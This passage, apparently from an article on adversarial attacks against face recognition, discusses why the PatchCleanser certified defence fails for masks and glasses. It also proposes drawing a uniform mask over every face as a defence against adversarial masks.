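For a face mask, each rectangle would therefore have to be larger than 80 by 160 pixels. PatchCleanser's proof requires the model to give the right answer with any two rectangles in place, and two of this size can hide more than half the image. For example, one could cover the mouth and chin while the other covers the eyes. Hardly anyone would be recognisable from what remains, so the system could certify almost no one. Lyu and colleagues found the same trend on ImageNet, where PatchCleanser's certified accuracy fell to nearly zero for patches 130 pixels wide.

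Glasses are also a problem, even though the frames cover little of the image. The proof applies only if a single rectangle hides the whole item, and a rectangle that covers a pair of glasses also hides both eyes. This is consistent with PatchCleanser's poor results against dodging with glasses and masks in the *RADAP* comparison.

There seems to be no certified result for face recognition yet. The method would also need adapting for an open-set system, which doesn't choose among a fixed set of answers. Impersonation might be the easier attack to defend against. If a door opened only when the face matched with each rectangle covering it in turn, at least one rectangle would hide the adversarial pattern, and the impersonator would have to pass that comparison with their own partly hidden face. Honest visitors would also have to pass every comparison, including those with their eyes covered.

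A defence against masks doesn't need to search the whole image, because the operator knows where a mask sits. The software could draw the same blue mask on every face, using only the eyes to position it. If the drawing covered the whole worn mask, and the worn mask's pattern affected neither the face detector nor the detected position of the eyes, the recogniser would receive the same image regardless of the pattern. The recognition rate for people in drawn blue masks would then hold for every adversarial mask, including masks made for one person and masks designed with full knowledge of the defence. These conditions are demanding, but an operator could test each one separately.
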